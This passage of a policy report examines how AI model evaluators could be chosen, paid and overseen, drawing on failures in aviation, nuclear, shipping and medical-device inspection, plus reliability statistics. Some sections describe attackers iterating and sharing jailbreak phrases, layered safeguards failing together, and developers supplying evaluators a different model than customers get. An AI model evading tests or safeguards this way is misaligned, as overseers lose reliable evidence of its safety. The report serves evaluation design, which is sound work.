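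California's two new laws put the penalties on the evaluator, although the developer chose the evaluator and gained from its favourable report. A small consultancy could lose its business while its client kept selling the model. A better rule would treat an evaluation by an unqualified evaluator as no evaluation. A developer with a duty to test would then have to pay for a second one and wait for it. The law would need a standard to define "qualified", and the standard would have no effect on the developer without such a law.

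### Minimal compliance and performance

Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when the law requires an assessment. He told Jefferson Public Radio that this makes it harder for assessors to win the support they need for deeper changes. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan worries instead that companies will test their models to reassure the public without really looking for problems, and she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this.

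Recent behaviour gives each side some support. Anthropic has given METR more access than any of these laws requires, and it might have offered less if lawyers had first listed the legal minimums. But OpenAI made a similar promise and began with a much narrower programme, and several companies that agreed to the Seoul commitments still had no published safety framework by December 2025. The 2023 White House commitments also had mixed results. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* cites an MIT Technology Review finding that companies had made some progress on red-teaming and cybersecurity but needed to do more to report capabilities publicly and to give third parties channels for reporting problems. When FedScoop asked 16 signatories in late 2024 whether they would keep their promises under a new president, only some explicitly said yes.

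The Gujarat experiment suggests that a legal duty to be audited matters less than how the auditors are chosen and paid. Audits were compulsory for both groups of plants, but auditors reported far more honestly when the plants neither chose nor paid them. So making audits compulsory would not be enough, but it would reach the developers least likely to volunteer.

O'Shaughnessy's concern applies most strongly to work that can't be reduced to a checklist, such as looking for dangers nobody has listed, and less to the basic conditions of an evaluation. If the law requires a qualified evaluator, 20 business days of access and a published report, a developer that does only the minimum has still done something useful.

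Under an earlier draft of SB 813, a state commission would have written two separate sets of standards, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Minimum compliance standards would have covered what was needed to meet the law, and advanced safety standards would have covered systems that went well beyond it. A legislator could make the first set binding and leave the second voluntary, with a public label for companies that met it. Legislators removed the commission and both sets of standards on 24 August. The software industry group BSA welcomed the change, arguing that impact assessments and risk management can ensure responsible development without the problems of third-party audits. However, developers carry out most of those assessments themselves, so outsiders still lack the independent check that an audit is meant to provide. The expert group's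 proposal for state baseline standards would revive the idea of binding minimum standards, and legislators can introduce bills to create them from 7 December.

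## What safety-critical industries do and how much of it carries over

Aviation, nuclear power, shipping and medical devices have had inspectors for decades, and ways of checking the inspectors. Each industry has also had a disaster or scandal that its inspectors failed to prevent. A committee writing rules for AI evaluators can learn at least as much from these failures as from the industries' rules.

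### Aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, sets minimum safety standards. National regulators write them into law and certify aircraft, airlines and pilots. ICAO audits the regulators rather than the aircraft, checking, for example, whether a country has enough qualified inspectors and makes airlines fix the problems those inspectors find.

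ICAO cannot punish a country whose safety oversight falls short of its standards, but other countries can. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, can bar that country's airlines from operating in the US (Trager, Harack and colleagues, *International Governance of Civilian AI*, 2023). Governments therefore have a commercial reason to fund their regulators properly.

Many aviation regulators still do poorly in safety audits. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* gives an average score of 68.67% for 2022 to 2024, which is roughly the share of audit questions on which a country could show compliance. The averages were lower for accident investigation (56.05%), resolving safety problems (57.14%) and surveillance (63.07%). Surveillance includes supervising people outside the regulator who do safety work on its behalf.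 An earlier ICAO page, *Safety Monitoring*, put the overall average at 66.30% by 2018, but the two figures may cover different countries, so they are weak evidence of improvement.

The best-known recent failure happened under one of the strongest regulators, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

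Good Morning America explains that the FAA delegates some certification work to manufacturers under a programme that Congress mandated. Boeing employees checked parts of Boeing's aircraft on the FAA's behalf. ASIS International reports a congressional finding that this left the FAA unaware of important safety information. Boeing also concealed a test in which its pilot found an MCAS failure "catastrophic". The pilot took about ten seconds to respond, while federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four.

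The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames Boeing's faulty assumptions, its lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Democratic staff wrote the report, but its central point isn't partisan. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification complied with the rules, which means the rules allowed an unsafe aircraft.

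The MAX was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and Boeing received an amended certificate instead of a new one. An AI developer has a similar incentive to present a new model as a small change to one that evaluators have already tested. The EU code's exemption for "similarly safe" models could encourage this.

Regulators outside the US had relied heavily on the FAA's certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, but they could still ground the aircraft themselves. After the second crash, China did so two days before the US. A country that accepts another country's AI evaluations should likewise keep the power to restrict a model on its own judgement.

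### Nuclear power

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety standards for nuclear plants, but they don't bind most countries unless national law adopts them. National regulators license and inspect the plants. The IAEA also organises peer reviews, in which experts from several countries examine a plant or a regulator, but only at the government's invitation. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which the industry founded after the Chernobyl accident, runs separate reviews in which staff from other plants visit a plant and criticise its practices.

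The IAEA's safeguards inspectors check that a country isn't diverting nuclear material to weapons, under agreements that bind the country. They don't judge whether a reactor is safe. A standard for developing and testing models has more in common with the agency's safety work, which is mostly voluntary, than with these inspections, though politicians who want an "IAEA for AI" often have the inspectors in mind.

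The safeguards model would also be an awkward fit. Trager and colleagues point out that inspections under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty verify the declarations only of countries without nuclear weapons. An AI equivalent would have to inspect the countries with the most capable developers, and those countries have the most secrets to protect.

Peer review has missed serious weaknesses. In 2007 an IAEA team praised Japan's legal framework for nuclear safety and advised the government to clarify its regulator's role, but the team had no power to make Japan act. The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. In 2011 a tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima Daiichi. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner.

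This is a reason to doubt that a government's AI institute will be neutral just because it is public. The US institute's parent department has told it to help secure American dominance of AI standards.

### Shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), a UN agency, adopts conventions on ship safety and pollution. A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, must enforce them. Most flag states delegate much of the inspection to classification societies, private bodies such as Lloyd's Register and DNV, which shipowners choose and pay.

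The IMO audits flag states, flag states supervise classification societies, and the EU inspects the societies it recognises. Port inspectors can board a foreign ship and detain it if it is unsafe, even if its certificates are valid.

In December 1999 the tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. Corrosion had weakened the hull. RINA, an Italian classification society, had surveyed the ship the month before. The owner had switched to RINA from another society the previous year. French courts convicted RINA along with the owner, the manager and the oil company Total, and the country's highest court upheld the convictions in 2012.

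The main classification societies now have rules for shipowners who switch from one society to another. The new society must obtain the ship's record from the old one and make sure overdue repairs are done before it issues a full certificate. AI evaluators could easily adopt a similar rule. When a developer changed evaluators, the old evaluator would hand over its unresolved findings, and the new one would have to report what happened to each.

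Port inspections could carry over too. A regulator in an importing country can run a short test on the version of a model its citizens use and compare the result with the official evaluation, though it can't detain the model as a port can detain a ship.

### Medical devices

In the EU, legislators write the safety requirements for medical devices. The manufacturer of a higher-risk device chooses and pays a notified body to assess it. National authorities designate and supervise the notified bodies.

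A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), exploited this system for years by filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. At least around 300,000 women received its implants. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, visited eight times in about ten years, always with advance notice. It didn't examine the company's business records, which could have shown what PIP was buying, or order tests of the implants. French government inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010.

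The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits or test devices, although they had to act on signs that something was wrong. By then the EU had changed the rules, and notified bodies must now make unannounced visits and test samples from production or the market. Experts from other countries and the European Commission also help assess the notified bodies.

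An AI evaluator could do the equivalent by buying access to the public product anonymously, repeating a few of its tests, and checking whether the results match those from the version the developer supplied. This would be cheap and might catch a developer that gave evaluators one model and customers another, but it wouldn't work for models used only inside the developer's company.

Fewer notified bodies qualified at first under the stricter rules, and manufacturers had to queue. In 2023 the EU extended its deadlines, in some cases to the end of 2028, to avoid shortages of devices. AI evaluators are even scarcer, so a demanding standard would need a long transition or provisional approvals.

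The Medical Device Single Audit Program is probably the best existing model for sharing evaluations across borders. Regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the US accept a single audit of a manufacturer's quality system. The regulators approve the auditing companies and watch some of the audits. An auditor that finds a very serious problem or suspects fraud must tell the regulators within five working days. Each regulator still decides whether to allow a device on sale. The manufacturer pays the auditor, so some conflict of interest remains, but the auditor must also satisfy the five regulators, who can withdraw its approval.

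| Industry | Who writes the rules | Who inspects | Who checks the inspectors | What failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | ICAO and national regulators | National regulators, with some work delegated to manufacturers | ICAO, and other countries' regulators | 737 MAX: Boeing staff did some of the FAA's checks, and Boeing withheld information |
| Nuclear power | National regulators, guided by IAEA standards | National regulators | IAEA peer reviews, by invitation | Fukushima: the regulator was too close to the industry |
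| Shipping | IMO and classification societies | Classification societies, for flag states | Flag states, the IMO and the EU; port inspectors recheck ships | *Erika*: a society passed a badly corroded ship |
| Medical devices in the EU | EU legislators | Notified bodies | National authorities, now with joint assessments | PIP: announced visits missed a fraud |

In all four cases, someone had already inspected the product or reviewed the regulator and found it acceptable.

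### Should public or private bodies evaluate AI?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine systems for auditing high-risk industries. Eight were American and covered aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity for nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth was the EU's system for large online platforms.

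They divided each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and asked whether public or private bodies did each part. Public bodies did more where an audit was "critical", meaning that:

- the risks were poorly understood
- a failure could badly harm outsiders
- checking a company's claims was costly
- the audit involved sensitive information

Public bodies also did more in markets with only a few large companies, since there were fewer audits to carry out.

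From this, Stein and colleagues derive a three-step procedure. A government first judges how critical an audit is. It then asks who has, or could build, the staff, skills and access to do the audit efficiently. Finally, it chooses the type of auditor that fits. For advanced AI, they recommend that public bodies, or experts they appoint, take a direct part in grey-box and white-box tests for critical risks. Private firms under public supervision could handle governance audits, most security audits and black-box benchmarks.

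In late 2026, embedded evaluations work in nearly the opposite way. Developers have given unusually deep access to private organisations they picked themselves.

The study also estimates how many staff a public body would need by scaling the number of people who work on each kind of audit in the US to an AI industry worth $25 billion, its figure for 2024. Each score in the table is an average of the factors that affect who audits, on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

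| Audit | Average score | Public staff | Scaled to the AI industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 2.66 | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 2.43 | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical devices | 2.29 | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Power-grid cybersecurity | 1.86 | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Advanced AI | 1.7–2.86 | – | Hundreds, if highly critical |

Stein and colleagues call these estimates rough. The nuclear figure comes from multiplying 40 people by at least 31, so a small error in the count would produce a large error in the total. The AI industry is also much bigger now. Still, a public body with a few dozen evaluators would probably be too small, since a single threat could need up to a dozen people.

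A bigger problem is that the range for AI's criticality runs from below power-grid cybersecurity to above nuclear cybersecurity, so the nine cases don't establish how critical AI is. A reader who thinks the risks are modest could follow the same three steps and conclude that private firms should do most of the work.

Another limitation, which the study acknowledges, is that it describes who does the auditing but not whether the auditing works. It assumes that an audit system works better when the auditor suits the conditions. Its finance case fits the pattern, with a low score and only 30 public staff, yet credit-rating agencies failed badly before 2008. The study describes aviation as having heavy public involvement at every step, but the FAA still relied on Boeing's employees. The recommendation is sensible for tests that involve weapons secrets, because few private groups could have the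 necessary clearances. For other tests, who chooses and pays the evaluator may matter more than whether the evaluator is public.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose applying the aviation and shipping model to civilian AI. Their International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions, which in practice mostly means countries, and leave each country to regulate its own companies. It would work like this:

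1. Countries agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI.
2. Each country writes them into law. It might license companies, data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips, and models trained with more than 10^24 operations.
3. The organisation checks the country's laws and whether its regulator can enforce them.
4. Certified countries refuse imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and may also refuse to sell them chips.
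5. Applying these trade restrictions can itself be a condition of certification.

A common weakness of international agreements is that each country would rather leave the burden of punishing an offender to others. Under the last step, a country that refused to enforce the rules would lose its own certificate.

The main attraction is secrecy, because American officials would examine American developers and no international inspector would need to see a model's weights or training methods. A smaller country could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, which would cost less than building its own regulator. Some evidence also supports using trade, as Trager and colleagues cite a study which found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

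A ban on imports made with uncertified models would be much harder to enforce than the aviation rules. An airport can turn away an aircraft, but a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to help design a car part. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. As more companies use AI, the ban could eventually cover almost everything a country exports.

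The other difficulty is the power of the US and China, which have most of the leading developers and whose goods few countries could easily refuse. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger version of the agreement might collapse if a few key markets left. Two of the 12 authors worked at Microsoft, which would benefit from uniform rules, though its competitors would too.

Evaluators still need to be checked even if their country is certified. An audit of the American system could easily have missed what Boeing's staff were doing on one aircraft. The organisation's auditors should therefore ask how a country supervises its evaluators and re-examine a few of their evaluations, instead of relying on the country's written rules.

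### How engineers set a target for failure

Safety engineers can often state how reliable a protective system must be. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic and programmable safety equipment, uses four safety integrity levels (SILs). These levels apply to safety functions, such as shutting a valve when the pressure in a chemical reactor gets too high.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, for a function in frequent or constant use |
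|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10^-6 to 10^-5 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10^-7 to 10^-6 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10^-8 to 10^-7 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10^-9 to 10^-8 |

Suppose the pressure in a reactor rises dangerously once every 10 years, and the company will tolerate at most one explosion every 50,000 years. The valve may then fail in at most 1 in 5,000 of these emergencies (10 ÷ 50,000), so it needs to meet SIL 3.

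Engineers estimate the failure rate of hardware from records of how often its parts break. Software doesn't wear out, and a bug causes a failure whenever the conditions that trigger it arise. For software, IEC 61508 therefore relies on development methods instead of a measured failure rate, and it calls for stricter design reviews and testing at higher safety integrity levels.

A filter that blocks requests for help with nerve agents looks like a safety function too. Suppose it misses 1 request in 1,000, at the border of SIL 2 and SIL 3. That would be respectable for a valve, because dangerous pressure doesn't come back 1,000 times in an afternoon to look for a gap. An attacker can. If each request is an independent attempt and nobody blocks the account, the chance that at least one of 1,000 requests gets through is:

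1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

A reliability target for an AI safeguard should therefore state how many attempts an attacker can make before someone notices.

### The rule of three

For a test with no failures at all, there is a simpler upper bound than the Wilson interval. If a system fails in each trial with probability p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean record would be only 5% likely:

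(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The last column of the table shows the cost at 100 million tokens per trial, the budget for AISI's larger attack simulations.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 30 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 300 billion |
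| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30 trillion |

To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, the lower limit of SIL 3, an evaluator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. After a single failure the bound rises to about 4.7/n, so the evaluator would need about 47,000 trials in total. (The Wilson interval needs slightly more clean trials than the rule of three because it allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end.)

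Aircraft designers also can't demonstrate the safety they need by testing alone. They aim for less than one catastrophic failure from a given cause in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating that would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying nonstop. So they calculate the risk from the known failure rates of components. If two sensors each fail in 1 flight in 10,000, and for unrelated reasons, both fail in only 1 flight in 100 million. On the Boeing 737 MAX, however, a single faulty sensor was enough to activate MCAS, the flight-control software that pushed the nose down.

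AI developers also use layers of safeguards, but these tend to fail together. Suppose a model's refusals and a separate filter each miss 1 dangerous request in 100. If their failures were independent, 1 request in 10,000 would get past both. But if 30% of the requests that get past the model also get past the filter, 3 in 1,000 get past both, 30 times as many. An evaluator should test the layers together before a developer multiplies their failure rates.

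### Why 30,000 clean trials of an AI model prove less

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Tests of a model against attackers usually break both assumptions.

An evaluator can generate 30,000 prompts by writing 30 and having software reword each one 1,000 times. If all the versions of a prompt succeed or fail together, the evaluator has effectively run only 30 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 10,000. The correct bound is probably somewhere in between, but results with no failures can't show where.

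Attackers also search for weaknesses that testing missed, whereas the weather an aircraft meets doesn't depend on what its certification tests left out. They keep prompts that work, drop those that don't and share their discoveries. A phrase that defeats the safeguards might turn up in fewer than one in a million random prompts, but once someone posts it online, thousands of people can use it the same day. The failure rate in the test then barely predicts the failure rate afterwards.

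More trials wouldn't solve this, though more varied ones would help. A skilled red team that spends a month trying to defeat a safeguard may provide better evidence than 30,000 automated prompts, even though nobody can turn the team's failure into a probability. A standard should forbid evaluators from reporting a rule-of-three bound for attacks by people who adapt their methods. Evaluators could still use it for accidental failures under fixed conditions, such as a model deleting the wrong file in a routine task.

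### What doesn't carry over

An aircraft type can fly for decades, so what investigators learn from one crash can protect thousands of later flights. A developer may replace an AI model within months, and evidence about one version applies less well to the next. Evaluators would have to decide which earlier results still applied, the kind of judgement that went wrong with the Boeing 737 MAX.

Engineers in safety-critical industries can test for known failures, such as cracked metal, leaking seals and frozen sensors. Researchers have no comparable list for AI models, which can fail in unfamiliar ways, as in the Hugging Face attack.

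Insurers and regulators can estimate the risks of nuclear power and aviation from long operating records. The world's commercial reactors have run for nearly 20,000 reactor-years in total, and airlines make tens of millions of flights a year. Nobody has similar data on how often a dual-use model leads to a catastrophe, and collecting it would mean waiting for catastrophes to happen.

Aviation also lacked these advantages when governments began certifying aircraft and pilots. Flying was new and accidents were common, and the rules improved as investigators learned more. The lack of records for AI is a good reason not to copy a target such as 1 in 10,000 into a standard, but inspections can begin without them.

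### What carries over

**Oversight of inspectors** carries over best because it depends more on people and incentives than on technology. Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" for AI, modelled on the board that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. It should also copy the newer medical-device rules by making unannounced checks and repeating some of the auditors' work. Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. Similar waiting periods might have made the relationship between the FAA and Boeing less close.

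American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems confidentially since 1976. They report to NASA, which doesn't regulate them and removes their names from the reports. The FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. A similar system could be set up for AI engineers now, because it needs no agreed test or threshold. A developer's staff may know about a near-miss months before an evaluator does, and they are more likely to report it to a body that can't fine their employer. The protection shouldn't cover deliberate violations, or a company could report its own misconduct to escape punishment.

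**Peer review.** Staff from one nuclear plant can often spot bad habits at another, and AI developers could similarly review one another's containment and monitoring. But nuclear operators in different countries rarely compete for customers, while AI developers do and would not want a rival's engineers near their training systems. It would be easier to start with government institutes reviewing one another's evaluations, since they have no products to protect. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, which organizes peer reviews of plants, keeps most of its findings confidential so that plants will be candid, but this means outsiders can't tell whether a plant acted on them. The institutes could keep the details private and publish the date of each review, the number of serious recommendations and how many remained unresolved a year later.
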